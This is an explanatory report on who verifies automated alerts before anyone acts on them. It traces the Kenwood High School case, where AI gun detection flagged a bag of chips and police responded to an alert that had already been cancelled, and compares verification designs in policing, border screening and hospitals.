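# Who verifies an automated alert before anyone acts on it

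## Automated alerts and the stages they pass through

An automated alert is a message from a detector, usually software, that something it looks for may be present. Some schools use such software to look for guns in security camera footage. Police forces compare number plates and faces with lists of stolen cars and wanted people, and online platforms scan uploaded files for illegal images. An alert that comes from matching a person, a plate or a file against a stored list is called a hit.

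A camera alert may pass through the software company's monitoring room, a school security office and a police dispatcher before an officer responds. Each of these is a stage, meaning any person, organisation or system that receives an alert and can pass it on, stop it or act on it. The acting party is the stage that acts on the person or thing flagged, for example by stopping or arresting someone or closing an account. It often has to take the alert on trust, so it matters a lot whether someone at an earlier stage checked it and whether that person knew checking was their job.

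### The five jobs

A chain has five jobs: detect, verify, relay, decide and act. The detector raises the alert. Verifying means comparing the alert with evidence to determine whether it is true, and the stage responsible for this is the verifier. Relaying means passing the alert on, whether or not anyone has checked it. Deciding means choosing the response, and acting means carrying it out. Verifying and deciding are easy to confuse because the same person often does both within a few seconds. But a reviewer can be sure that the object on the screen is a gun and still not know whether to call the police, because the man holding it may be a police officer.

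One person may do several of the five jobs, or none of them. In a shop whose cameras compare customers' faces with photographs of banned shoplifters, a guard gets an alert on his phone, compares the photograph with the man by the door, decides that they match, and asks the man to leave. He has verified, decided and acted. In an office block, the night manager might get a copy of every alert for information. She isn't expected to do anything, and she does none of the jobs. But she has the picture and a telephone, so she can relay an alert that worries her, which makes her a stage in the chain even if its designers never counted her.

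The public schools of Baltimore County, Maryland, run a longer chain, using gun detection software from Omnilert, a Virginia company. *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026) describes how the software scores each possible weapon and how the company's monitoring staff review those above a set threshold before passing them to school security. The district's *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (Baltimore County Public Schools, 2025) does not mention this first check. It names the Department of School Safety as the verifier. Trained staff there validate or cancel each alert, and they notify the police if they validate it. A cancellation is a message that withdraws an alert already sent. Other administrators receive both alerts and cancellations, but only "for awareness purposes", which puts them in the night manager's position.

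Omnilert and the school district both use the word "verify" for what their staff do with an alert. After a false alarm at Kenwood High School in October 2025, CBS News' *A.I. gun detection false alarm at school* quoted an Omnilert spokesperson as saying that the image was "verified and forwarded within seconds" to the district's safety team for assessment. It also quoted the superintendent, Myriam Rogers, as saying that "humans have to verify" what the software finds. If the safety team still had to assess the image, Omnilert's staff had not settled whether the alert was true, and forwarding an alert or signing it off is not verification.

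Vendors sell their systems partly on speed. In a press release for the third generation of its software, Omnilert claimed that its monitoring staff can verify a weapon in as little as three seconds. That is enough time to look at a picture, but hardly enough to call the school or find a second camera. According to Matthews, the notification sent to the school can also include an enlarged image with the suspected weapon highlighted, so the person who opens it sees the software's conclusion before forming their own. A quick look at a highlighted image is not an independent check, which would require either evidence that the detector and earlier stages did not use or a judgement made without knowing their conclusions.

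### Why detectors raise so many false alarms

A false alarm is an alert raised when the target is absent. Detectors produce many of them, largely by design. The software scores each object, and a person sets the threshold score for raising an alert. In gun detection, a lower threshold catches more guns but also mistakes more umbrellas for guns. *Setting the threshold for high throughput detectors* (2017) reports tests of anomaly detectors for computer security in which a threshold that produced fewer alerts reduced both false and true positives.

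The right threshold depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Suppose the score is a calibrated probability *p* that there is a gun, a miss does harm *M* and a false alarm does harm *F*. An alert is worth raising when the expected harm of not alerting, *p* × *M*, exceeds the expected harm of a false alarm, (1 − *p*) × *F*, which happens when *p* is above *F* / (*F* + *M*). If a false alarm wastes one look by a reviewer, and a missed gun is ten thousand times worse, the software should raise an alert whenever the probability is above about one in ten thousand.

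Those figures are invented, but vendors reason the same way. Omnilert said in a statement carried by WMAR-2 News (*Students sue Baltimore County schools, police*) that it sends "anything that could be a firearm" to trained people because missing a real gun is the worst outcome. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022), a computer security paper on attackers who misuse a computer's own built-in tools, similarly recommends raising more false positives for analysts to sift rather than risking missing a real attack.

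This reasoning holds only if *F* is small, which requires a person to check each alert. Without a reviewer, a false alarm can bring armed officers to a child. If missing a gun is fifty times worse than that, the formula puts the threshold at 1 in 51, or about 2%, roughly two hundred times higher than before. A threshold chosen for a system with a reviewer is therefore badly wrong when the reviewer is off duty, and the software does not adjust it.

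Even a low threshold cannot detect a gun that isn't visible to the cameras. Omnilert's software was running at Antioch High School in Nashville in January 2025 when a student shot and killed another student. Undark's *As More Schools Turn to AI Weapons Detection, Questions Persist* reports the company's explanation that the shooter had not brandished the gun in view of the cameras running the software.

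### What one reviewer can do

How much a check achieves depends on the base rate, the share of all cases in which the thing sought is present. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* borrows an example from the computer scientist Stefan Axelsson, in which a disease affects one person in 10,000 and a test wrongly flags 1% of healthy people. If 10,000 people take the test, about 100 healthy people test positive along with the one who is ill. Even if the test never misses a case, only about one in 101 positive results is correct. People who see the 1% and assume that a positive result is almost certainly correct are committing the base-rate fallacy.

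Specialists also overlook the base rate. The team that borrowed Axelsson's example had found far more false positives than it expected, and only later traced them to the base rate. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (Erbacher, 2022) revisits Axelsson's original warning from 2000 and argues that the field still has no clear understanding of what a low false alarm rate is.

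Suppose the detector has raised 1,000 alerts, of which 10 are real, roughly the proportion in Axelsson's example. A good reviewer then checks them, passing on 95% of the real alerts and only 5% of the false ones.

| | Real | False | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts she receives | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |
| Alerts she passes on | 9.5 | 49.5 | 59 |
| Alerts she stops | 0.5 | 940.5 | 941 |

About 59 alerts go forward, and 9.5 / 59, or about 16%, of them are real. The reviewer has removed 94% of the alerts and raised the share of real ones from 1% to 16%, while losing one real alert in twenty. An alert she approves is still false about five times out of six, because false alerts were 99 times as common as real ones to begin with and she let through a twentieth of them. To make an approved alert as likely to be true as false, she would have to let through fewer than 1% of the false ones.

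An alert can still be probably wrong after a human has reviewed it. An officer who hears that a human has confirmed a gun may well assume the alert is probably right. A 16% chance of a gun in a school justifies a visit, but officers should arrive prepared for the 84% chance that there is no gun.

Baltimore County's figures follow the same pattern. According to Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education, as reported by Matthews, Omnilert's monitoring filtered out 96% of the objects the software flagged. Fewer than 1% of the alerts that reached the district between November 2023 and November 2025 required notifying the police. If both rates hold for the same period, fewer than one flag in 2,500 required police notification. The other alerts were not all false alarms, because some showed replica weapons or objects that deserved a closer look. The figures also don't cover any real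 guns that the reviewers wrongly filtered out.

### Trust in the machine and trust in other people

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without looking for evidence against it. *Michael is better than Mehmet* quotes a definition by Mosier and colleagues in a discussion of hiring software. The definition covers omission errors, where people miss a problem because the machine did not flag it, and commission errors, where they follow the machine when it is wrong.

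Diffusion of responsibility is people's tendency to do less when others could also act. *Moral disengagement in psychiatric inpatient care for individuals who engage in self-injury* describes how responsibility can become spread across staff, roles, shifts and procedures, so that a team accepts a plan without anyone taking responsibility for revisiting it.

Reviewers may fail to check an alert because they trust the software (automation bias) or because they assume someone else has checked it (diffusion of responsibility). A reviewer working alone can suffer from automation bias but has nobody to leave the work to. Ten reviewers who all distrust the software may still let an alert through because each assumes another has checked it. Better information about the detector's error rate might therefore help the lone reviewer but do little for the ten. According to the *International AI Safety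 Report 2026* (2026), the size and persistence of automation bias vary with the task, the interface and who is accountable.

### Three ways a chain fails

A chain can fail because nobody checks the alert, somebody checks it badly, or the result of the check does not reach whoever acts on the alert.

Reviewers can stop checking alerts simply because there are too many. *An AI-Based Public Health Data Monitoring System* (2025) describes reviewers who faced thousands of statistical alerts a day. They gave up on the alerts and went back to inspecting the data by hand, guided by intuition and information such as news reports. They also couldn't tell a calm day from a badly calibrated detector, which gave them even less reason to look at the alerts. One remedy is to set the alert threshold according to how many alerts reviewers can handle. *Setting the threshold for high throughput detectors* derives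 its threshold from a limit of one alert a minute on average, and the detector then produced 0.64 a minute.

Checking can also lapse when the number of alerts is manageable and nobody is biased. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who hands a task to an AI system and then chooses how much effort to put into checking the result. More effort catches more errors, but with diminishing returns, and each further bit of checking is more burdensome than the last. The worker stops when more checking no longer seems worthwhile to them, and they may have much less at stake than the institution does. For some workers the best choice is not to check at all, and a small difference in how well they spot errors can switch them between checking and not checking. The model is about delegated tasks, so applying it to alerts is an extrapolation. It seems a fair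 one wherever reviewers spend their own time checking but mistakes harm someone else.

Bad checking is better documented than good checking. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, highlights an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside ratings they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten ratings were all correct, to build trust in the system, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the supplied rating was wrong, the share of mammograms that inexperienced readers rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8%, and the share for very experienced readers fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The system was simulated, so the exact figures do not carry over to any product in use, but these specialists had the evidence in front of them and still went along with a wrong answer most of the time. In a cruder case, a Florida middle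 school went into lockdown over a clarinet, even though the vendor's analysts are supposed to confirm each alert before they notify anyone, as Jacobs reported in *A Florida school went into lockdown after AI flagged a clarinet*.

A correct review helps only if the people acting on the alert know its result. At Kenwood, the district's safety staff reviewed the alert and correctly cancelled it, but the principal had not noticed the cancellation when she reported the alert, so officers came anyway.

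## How a cancelled gun alert reached the police

The Kenwood alert passed through seven stages in 19 minutes, and the safety staff whose job was to verify it got the answer right within the first two. Tracing the chain means going through the stages in order and noting, for each, the time, what the people there saw, what they did, and what they assumed was already settled and so didn't check themselves. People rarely write down such assumptions, so a tracer usually has to infer them from what people did next.

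### The chain, stage by stage

On the evening of 20 October 2025, Taki Allen, 16, was waiting with three friends outside Kenwood High School for a ride home from football practice. He had been eating Doritos. Omnilert's software, running on a nearby school camera, flagged what he was holding as a possible gun.

Most of the times in the table come from Baltimore County Public Schools. Entries marked "alleged" come from a lawsuit the four students filed in November 2026, mainly as described in IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun* (2026). Everything in the last column is inference. A school resource officer is a police officer who works in a school.

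| Stage | Time (p.m.) | Saw | Did | Took to be settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omnilert's detector | Shortly before 7:04 (alleged) | Frames from a school camera | Flagged a possible gun, with a 90% confidence rating (alleged) | Not applicable |
| Omnilert's monitoring staff | By 7:04 | An image from the camera | Forwarded it with a short video and the camera's location | That it looked enough like a gun to send on |
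| District safety office, with a police sergeant | 7:05–7:06 | The alert | Cancelled it | That there was no gun, and that nobody else would act |
| Principal | 7:17 | The alert on a phone, but not the cancellation | Reported it to the resource officer, with a screenshot (alleged) | That the alert was still open |
| School resource officer | 7:17–7:21 | The principal's report and the screenshot (alleged) | Called the precinct and forwarded the image (alleged) | That the principal's report was up to date |
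| Precinct | 7:21 (alleged) | A report of a suspicious person with a weapon | Sent officers | That the school had good grounds for the report |
| Officers on scene | From 7:23 | The same report, and the picture (alleged) | Drew guns, handcuffed and searched | That someone there might be armed |

The safety office and the principal both received the alert. The safety office cancelled it in two minutes, but 11 minutes after the cancellation the principal passed the alert on through the resource officer and the precinct. According to the lawsuit, the system automatically sent the cancellation to everyone who had received the original alert. Anyone who heard about the gun from the principal but wasn't on that list would not have received the cancellation.

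The wording also became more certain as the alert was passed on. Omnilert's staff forwarded an image of "what appeared to be a firearm", according to the company's spokesperson in The Baltimore Banner's *Baltimore County school gun detection system mistook a bag of chips*. The first officer to arrive was responding to a report of a person with a weapon. Nobody on the second route is known to have had any evidence beyond the alert that the safety office had already rejected. But a call from the school's own officer may well have sounded to the precinct like a new report from someone who had seen a gun.

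### What the inspector general found

Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education investigated after people complained that the system was ineffective and flagged disadvantaged students and students of color more than others. The office sent its findings to the superintendent in November 2025. A year later, its *Current Reports* page listed nothing from before August 2026, so the findings here come from press accounts.

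The Baltimore Banner reported that fifteen people received the Kenwood notification, five from the school system and ten from the police department. The superintendent told CBS News that emergency response staff get the information once someone has verified a credible threat, but the police received this alert without the safety office ever validating it. According to the lawsuit, this happened because the district had set the system to notify administrators and police as soon as Omnilert's own staff approved an alert.

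Fewer than 1% of the district's alerts required police, so almost all were cancelled. Anyone who knew this would have guessed that a 13-minute-old alert had probably been cancelled too. But a principal looking at a picture of a possible gun may not know this, or may not want to rely on it.

She had opened the alert as a text message, followed a link to the video and paused it to enlarge the image. According to the report, zooming in on a phone "could cause the user to overlook the cancellation text message". She said she noticed the cancellation only after watching the video, trying to contact safety staff and speaking to police, who told her they had already cleared the school grounds.

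Investigators heard that administrators and principals had received in-person training before the district switched the system on, but couldn't confirm this because the district produced no attendance logs. They found that the district had held only a few meetings about the alerts and had given no individual training.

Once the police get involved, the district loses control over alert notifications, which the inspector general considered potentially dangerous, according to WMAR-2 News' *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color*. The safety office can cancel an alert in Omnilert's system, but this doesn't call back a patrol car that has already been sent.

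The inspector general recommended that the safety office review how many people receive alerts, and that staff use Omnilert's app instead of text messages so everyone sees alerts in the same format. The inspector general also called for training executive school staff and the police on the alert protocols twice a year. The district said it would adopt the recommendations, and that it had retrained all administrators and its police partners that November. These changes are sensible, but none gives the safety office a direct way to stop officers already on their way.

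### The lawsuit and the replies

The students filed their suit on 17 November 2026 in Baltimore County Circuit Court, according to WSVN's *Maryland high students filed lawsuit after chips bag triggered armed police response*. The defendants include Omnilert, the county, the school board, the principal, several police officers and the district's executive director of school safety, one of the three people who had cancelled the alert. The claims include unreasonable search and seizure, false arrest, false imprisonment and negligence. The students want damages, and CBS News' *Baltimore County students sue over AI system* reports that they also want the court to bar the district from using Omnilert until it improves its training and protocols. No court has ruled on the allegations.

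The lawsuit alleges that Omnilert's monitoring staff approved the image before it went to the school, and the company had largely said the same in October 2025. It is unclear how reliable that approval was, since the safety office cancelled the alert within two minutes. In a statement about the lawsuit reported by WMAR-2 News, Omnilert credited the school's safety staff with reviewing the alert but did not mention the earlier review by its own staff.

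The students also allege that the responding officers had the picture of Allen and didn't look at it before they drew their guns. Their lawyer, Len Kamdang, told Kelleher in *AI mistook a bag of chips for a gun* that all the officers had photos of one of the boys holding a bag of chips. Allen said in 2025 that police showed him the image. By his account, then, at least one officer had it at the scene, but that doesn't establish when the officers received it or whether anyone opened it on the way. Dispatch records and body camera footage could help establish both.

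The complaint also quotes text messages sent after the search. The resource officer allegedly told the principal that it had been a "bag of chips not a gun", with a laughing emoji, and she allegedly replied "Bwahahaha, thanks for checking". News reports presented the exchange as callous. If the quotation is accurate, it may also show that she thought of the police visit as the check. In that case, she had asked armed officers to verify an alert without realising that they would arrive prepared for a gun.

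Omnilert apologised to the students for their fear and said it would respond in court. It said everyone who received the alert had been told of the cancellation, and that "a canceled alert must stay canceled". The district and the police declined to comment on the suit. In 2025 the police had said that officers "responded appropriately and proportionally based on the information provided at the time". That statement does not make clear whether the information included the picture or the cancellation.

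### Where the accounts conflict

Accounts differ on what set off the detector. Omnilert blamed the lighting, the coloration on the bag and the way Allen was holding it. The inspector general wrote that the software had reacted to the position and angle of Allen's hand, which held an unidentified item near his hip or pocket, and had not detected the bag as a threat. Allen told the Banner that he had put the empty bag in his pocket some minutes before the police came, which could fit that description. He also said that the image police showed him looked like a bag of chips. Omnilert's spokesperson maintained that most people would still see a gun in the image, but declined to share it, citing the company's privacy policy.

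The students' lawyer, Lon Engel, says that the principal "overrides the cancellation", but the inspector general says she hadn't seen it. Overriding a cancellation and not knowing about it are different failures that need different remedies. A rule against reopening cancelled alerts would stop a principal who disagrees with the safety office, but not one who doesn't know that the office has cancelled the alert.

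Accounts differ even on the order of events. CBS News' report on the lawsuit puts the cancellation after officers had confirmed there was no weapon. The district's timeline puts it 17 minutes before the first officer arrived, and the lawsuit and Omnilert also say the cancellation came first, so the CBS version appears to be a mistake. CBS also says officers detained four students and searched one, while the lawsuit says they handcuffed and searched all four.

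The inspector general's 1% figure has also changed in the retelling. The lawsuit says it means that more than 99% of alerts were false positives, and The New Republic's *Cops Detained Teens at Gunpoint After AI Misidentified Bag of Chips* repeats the claim. This interpretation leaves out the alerts for replica weapons.

The accounts also differ on race. All four students are Black, and Allen's grandfather, Lamont Davis, believes that bias played a part. The inspector general found no bias in the software, which according to the report responds to moving objects and doesn't take race into account. That finding doesn't address Davis's other question, which was whether the principal would have alerted the authorities if the boys had been white.

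### One person's mistake, or the design

The simplest explanation is that human review worked and the principal broke procedure, and the district's timeline supports much of this. Trained staff looked at the alert, saw that there was no gun and cancelled it. They could have told the principal it was cancelled if she had got through to them at 7:17. The district says that administrators should deal directly with its central security staff.

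This explanation is weaker because it assumes that the principal knew the procedure and was able to follow it. The district's spokesperson, Gboyinde Onijala, initially told the Banner that the principal had followed protocol by alerting the resource officer, and corrected this only later that week. If the spokesperson could get the procedure wrong with no emergency under way, a principal could easily get it wrong while looking at a picture of a possible gun. The missing training records also weaken the district's case. If the principal tried to reach safety staff before she reported the alert, she had attempted roughly what the procedure required, but the published accounts don't establish when she tried.

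Other people besides the principal could also have stopped the response. The resource officer called the precinct, and the published timeline doesn't show him contacting the safety office first. The police department had ten people on the alert list and a sergeant who had helped to cancel the alert, yet it sent a patrol. Diffusion of responsibility among the 15 recipients may also have contributed. The district's remedies included reminding resource officers about after-hours procedures, which suggests that it didn't see the principal's call as the only problem. Julian Jones, a county councilman and former fire chief, told The Baltimore Banner that when something really bad happens, "you have multiple failure points".

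The other explanation is that the design made a failure like this likely. The system sent pictures of possible guns "for awareness" to people who could call the police but were expected not to act. A different principal with the same phone and training could also have enlarged the image and missed the cancellation, and few people would find it natural to do nothing about a gun at their school.

The district's staff had received thousands of alerts since 2023, and the press accounts describe only this one ending with a police response to a cancelled alert. That record does not rule out a bad design, because a failure that is very unlikely on each occasion can still be likely over time. If the chance that a recipient reports a cancelled alert to the police is *q*, and the alerts are independent, the chance of at least one such report in *n* cancelled alerts is 1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*. With *q* at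 one in 5,000 and *n* at 5,000, this is about 63%.

Those numbers are invented, and nobody has published the real *q*. The district could estimate it by counting how often principals and other recipients contacted the police, or tried to, after a cancellation. Near misses would be especially useful, because a rate is hard to estimate from one bad outcome.

The available evidence suggests that the system's design explains more of what happened than the principal's mistake does. The incident would not have happened without her call, but the alert list and the text format made the mistake easy to make, and the later stages did not correct it. There are still reasons to send alerts to principals, who can lock doors or might recognise a prop from the school play. If the system had held back her copy of the alert until the safety office had decided, she would have had no open alert to report, but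 in a real shooting the same delay would have given the school about two minutes less warning.

### Questions to ask at each stage

Someone tracing an alert should ask the people at every stage the same questions, including those who received it only for information, and look for a record that confirms each answer.

1. When did the alert arrive, when did someone open it, and when did they act? The published timeline gives the principal's report at 7:17 but not the moment she opened the message. The lawsuit says only that she did so more than ten minutes after the cancellation.
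2. What was on the screen? The tracer should open the same kind of message on the same kind of phone, and enlarge the picture. A clean copy of the image from the vendor would not have revealed the problem with the cancellation text.
3. What did these people think their job was, and how had they learned it? Their answers should come before anyone shows them the written procedure.
4. What did they believe that someone else had already checked? If they say that an earlier stage "verified" the alert, the tracer should find out what that stage compared it with.
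5. Whom could they contact, including people the procedure doesn't mention? On paper, the route from the Kenwood principal to the precinct did not exist.
6. What did they pass on, word for word, and how does it differ from what they received? Call recordings and dispatch logs are better evidence here than memory.
7. How would they have learned of a cancellation, and whom could they still have stopped once they knew?
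8. Would someone else with the same message, training and authority have done the same thing?

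## Choosing who verifies

Baltimore County had its own safety office check gun alerts. The office was right about the Kenwood alert but could not keep the officers away. A verifier can use only the evidence that reaches her and stop only the people who wait for her answer, and both depend on her place in the chain. Designers mostly choose among the vendor, the organization that owns the record that the alert matched, a separate unit between the detector and the responders, and the responders themselves.

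### The vendor or monitoring centre

ZeroEyes, a Pennsylvania company, runs gun detection software on its customers' existing cameras. The software sends an image of any possible weapon to the company's operations centre, where staff decide whether it shows a threat. If they think an image from a school does, they notify the police and the school's leaders, and nobody at the school has to check the image first.

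The staff can study the camera image, and since they look at similar ones all day, they should be better than most people at telling a rifle from an umbrella. But they don't know the school, and they can't walk down the corridor to look.

ZeroEyes had sent clients about 4,000 alerts nationwide in 2026, by its own count, when the Las Vegas television station KTNV reported the figure. More than 160 of them, or about 4%, led police to apprehend someone. An apprehension doesn't necessarily mean an arrest, or prove that there was a gun. The other alerts weren't necessarily false alarms, because a man with a rifle may have left before the police came or had every right to carry it. Some alerts may not have called for police. Michael Saunders, who works on the security team of a Las Vegas school that uses the software, told KTNV that the school hears about anything "somewhat suspicious". The count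 also leaves out the images that staff rejected, so nobody outside the company can work out how many the check removes. As Jacobs noted, ZeroEyes has released little data on its accuracy.

The best-known case of human review going wrong is a school lockdown over a clarinet. On 9 December 2025 the software flagged a student at Lawton Chiles Middle School in Oviedo, Florida. He was holding the clarinet "in the position of a shouldered rifle", according to the police report obtained by News 6 in *Why AI, and a student with a clarinet, put a Seminole County school on lockdown* (2025). He was wearing a military costume for a themed dress-up day. Human reviewers confirmed the threat and alerted the police, according to Reason's *Brickbat* (2025), and the school went into a "code red" lockdown.

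An officer searched classrooms and found nothing. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI systems caused harm, dispatchers then looked more closely at the flagged image and told him the rifle might be a band instrument. He found the student in the band room, where students were hiding. News 6 instead credits officers who reviewed the security cameras.

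If the dispatchers' account is right, the picture the reviewers had approved was clear enough to raise the doubt, but nobody noticed until a second look. The reviewers probably also didn't know that students had come in costume, which everyone in the building knew. They might have learned this in half a minute by phoning the front office.

A vendor has reasons to forward a doubtful image. A missed shooting could ruin the company, while most of the harm from a false alarm falls on the school. In Oviedo, where the district pays ZeroEyes $250,000 for the service, the principal had to explain the lockdown to parents and asked them to talk to their children about the dangers of pretending to have a weapon.

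Burglar alarm companies have worked in much the same way for decades. When a sensor trips, an operator at a monitoring centre phones the property and then perhaps a keyholder. If nobody answers with the right password, the operator calls the police. The operator usually has less evidence than a ZeroEyes reviewer, because an unanswered call is as consistent with a pet tripping the sensor in an empty house as it is with a burglary.

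Most burglar alarms that police attend are false, and some cities no longer send officers to unchecked ones. Under "verified response", which Salt Lake City adopted in 2000, someone must confirm signs of a break-in before police are sent. Often a private guard sent by the alarm company does this, though some cities accept video or sound from the property. The rule moves the cost of a false alarm from the police to the alarm company and its customer, who can fix the sensor. It also delays the police when the burglary is real, and a guard may encounter the burglar. Cities usually exempt panic buttons and hold-up alarms, because people trigger them deliberately and minutes may matter.

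### The body that owns the record

Unlike a gun alert, a hit on a plate or name can be wrong even when the detector has matched it perfectly, because the record may be out of date. Only the agency that keeps the underlying paperwork can confirm whether the record is current, and a long-standing rule in American policing requires it to do so.

The National Crime Information Center (NCIC) is an FBI-run index of warrants, missing people, stolen cars and similar records. Police agencies enter their own records and remain responsible for them. The agency that entered a record must confirm it before another agency takes official action on it, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *24x7 Hit Confirmation Requirements* (2020). Official action includes arresting a wanted person, detaining a missing person, seizing stolen property and charging someone with violating a protection order.

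The procedure runs like this:

1. An officer's query produces a hit. A dispatcher compares it with what the officer asked about and, if they are reasonably close, tells the officer.
2. The officer's agency sends a confirmation request to the agency that entered the record. It marks the request urgent if the hit is the only reason for holding someone, and routine if, for example, it already has the person on local charges.
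3. The agency that owns the record looks up the warrant or theft report. It has ten minutes to answer an urgent request and one hour to answer a routine one. The two agencies have to establish that the person or property is the one in the record and that the record is still valid. The owner must also say what it wants done, such as whether it will collect a wanted person from another state.
4. If no answer comes, the officer's agency sends a second request, with a copy to the authority that supervises the silent agency's access to NCIC. That authority must then cancel the record. A third request goes to the FBI's staff as well.

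The fourth step sets a default in advance, so that a record is removed if the agency responsible for it does not confirm it. At Kenwood the default was the opposite, since an alert stayed open for anyone who had not noticed the cancellation.

The agency must reply within ten minutes, but its reply need not be final. Nlets, the network that carries these messages between agencies, allows four replies in its *Hit Confirmation Transactions (YQ/YR)*: yes, no, still confirming, and valid but awaiting a decision on extradition. Either of the last two must come with a time. An agency can therefore meet the deadline while a driver is still waiting at the roadside.

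Under the Illinois State Police's *LEADS Operating Manual Hit Procedure Chapter* (2021), an unconfirmed hit can give an officer reasonable grounds to detain people or property at the scene while someone checks it. It does not give probable cause, the stronger grounds that an arrest requires, until the owning agency has confirmed the record and there is a document to prove it. The rule is less protective than it sounds, because a detention can begin at gunpoint and the driver has to stay there either way.

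Even a confirmed hit may not justify an arrest. The driver of a car stolen two years ago may have bought it in good faith, so the officer needs other facts as well. The U.S. Department of Justice lists gang, violent person and supervised release records among those that agencies need not confirm, since they don't normally justify an arrest. An unconfirmed hit on one of these records can still change how an officer approaches a car.

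The agency that owns a record can confirm that it is still current, but can't see whether the car that triggered the alert matches it. Suppose a plate reader misreads an 8 as a 3, and the resulting plate belongs to a stolen car. If the request contains only the misread plate, the owning agency will correctly reply that the car with that plate is still missing, even though the driver is innocent. The agency that has the car in front of it therefore has to compare the car with the record.

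The rule also costs money, because an agency that enters such records must be able to confirm them at any hour. This is hard for a small force with nobody in the office at night, but it can arrange for another agency, such as a local dispatch centre, to answer requests for it. That agency needs to see the actual file, because otherwise it can only reread the entry that produced the hit.

### A separate unit in between

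European countries each have a Passenger Information Unit that checks airline passengers. The unit is separate from the airlines and does not make arrests. Airlines send it booking data, known as passenger name records, and its software compares the data with police databases and with profiles based on past cases. A profile might pick out a last-minute ticket bought with cash on a route that drug smugglers use.

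The law then requires a person to review each match individually before the unit asks the police, customs or another authority to act. The principle behind this, according to the European Commission's (2020) review of the law, is that nobody should suffer a serious consequence from automated processing alone. The reviewers can search other records and compare dates of birth, but they don't meet the passenger. They often have hours to check a match, because the data arrives before the flight.

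In 2019 the software flagged 0.59% of all passengers for further examination, and the units passed 0.11% of all passengers on to the authorities, according to Commission statistics cited by the EU's data protection board. About 81% of those flagged therefore went no further. *Mass surveillance of external travellers may go on, says EU's highest court*, by the digital rights group EDRi, reports that the EU's Court of Justice cited five wrong identifications in every six, or 83%. The two figures are so close that they may come from the same data.

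The review removes 81% of the matches, but the figures don't show how often it is right. Any wanted person the reviewers wrongly clear is counted in that 81%, and some of the 110 people they forward will have done nothing. To find out how often they are right, the units would need to hear back from the authorities. The European Commission found that in some countries they hear little, because the authorities cite confidentiality, data protection or ongoing investigations. Reviewers who never learn what happened to the people they forwarded can't tell whether they are too strict or too lax.

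The reviewer also needs to know what she is looking for. *A Directive altered beyond recognition* explains that a 2022 Court of Justice judgment required countries to set clear, precise and objective criteria for the review. Without criteria, two reviewers could treat the same passenger differently and both report that they had reviewed the match.

Under the rules for ETIAS, the EU's travel authorisation for visitors who don't need a visa, one unit verifies automated matches and another decides on the application. Software compares each application with security and migration databases and grants the authorisation automatically if nothing matches. If there is a match, a central unit at Frontex, the EU's border agency, has up to 12 hours to check whether the applicant is the person in the record. If he is, or if doubt remains, a national unit examines the application and decides, normally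 within 96 hours of its submission. Because the tasks are separate, neither unit can assume that the other has done its job. A mistake can still make the applicant miss a trip, but he normally learns of it at home instead of at a border post.

Hospitals have less time, and the evidence on outcomes is better. Kaiser Permanente, an American health care organisation, runs a system called Advance Alert Monitor in 21 hospitals in northern California. Every hour, the system estimates each ward patient's risk of dying on the ward or needing an unplanned transfer to intensive care within the next 12 hours, and it raises an alert when that risk reaches 8%. About 92% of patients at that threshold would not deteriorate in that time, so sending every alert straight to the ward would interrupt many people unnecessarily.

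In the two hospitals that first tried the system, clinicians saw the scores on their own screens. When the organisation expanded it, managers removed the scores from those screens and had a remote nurse review the alerts first (Paulson, Dummett and colleagues, 2020, *What Do We Do After the Pilot Is Done?*). She reads the patient's chart and, if it supports the alert, calls a rapid-response nurse at the hospital to review the case together. The rapid-response nurse then assesses the patient and contacts the doctor, who decides on treatment. Later, the remote nurse checks the chart to make sure these steps were taken.

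*Advance Alert Monitor Program* (2023), from AHRQ, a US federal agency for health care research, adds that the rapid-response nurse has three hours to act and record what she did. Nurses have complied more than 90% of the time. Someone is therefore responsible for the alert at each stage, and someone notices if it is not followed up.

The workload is manageable too. Paulson and colleagues put the number at about 16,000 alerts a year, or roughly 44 a day across all 21 hospitals. The reviewers who gave up on public health alerts faced thousands a day. Kaiser also pays for the equivalent of 4.2 full-time rapid-response nurses at each hospital, enough to keep one on duty around the clock. These nurses have no regular patients.

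Escobar and colleagues (2020), in *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In-Hospital Clinical Deterioration*, compared patients who reached the alert threshold at 19 hospitals before and after each one switched the system on. Within 30 days of reaching it, patients had died in 15.8% of the 15,487 hospital stays with the system and 20.4% of the 28,462 without it. After adjusting for how ill the patients were and for other differences, the researchers estimated that the risk of death was 16% lower with the system (95% confidence interval, 10% to 22%). That would mean about 520 fewer deaths a year (plausible range, 209 to 831). They found no increase in deaths among patients who never triggered an alert, whose nurses might have been busy elsewhere.

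Only the first three hospitals joined in random order. The researchers found no consistent change in treatment that would explain the lower death rate, and they could not rule out a broader change in hospital culture. More important for choosing a verifier, the comparison was with ordinary care without alerts. No hospital in the comparison sent the same alerts directly to the ward, so the results don't show how much the remote nurse contributed.

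Escobar and colleagues cite work by Bedoya and colleagues on another automated warning score, which frontline nurses largely ignored and which changed neither deaths nor intensive care admissions. The score and the hospitals were different, so the contrast proves little on its own, but it fits Kaiser's reason for shielding ward staff from the raw alerts.

At its threshold, the model flags only 49% of the patients who deteriorate. Reviewing alerts can't help the patients it misses, so ward staff still have to watch for them.

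### The acting party

A police plate reader photographs number plates, turns them into text and compares them with a list of wanted vehicles. A common rule is that the officer who gets a hit must read the plate himself before stopping the car. He compares the characters and the state with those in the hit, and checks whether the make and colour fit. This takes a few seconds. In *Green v. San Francisco*, police skipped this check and stopped a woman at gunpoint over a misread plate.

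The Illinois State Police procedure for hits in general gives the officer several chances to catch a mistake. The dispatcher first repeats the details the officer gave, so the officer can check that the search used the right ones. If the hit differs from those details, the dispatcher says "no exact match" and stresses the differences. The officer then compares the description with the car or person in front of them. Some near misses reach the officer by design, because the dispatcher still treats a 17-character vehicle identification number as a match when one character differs from the record, if both vehicles are of the same type.

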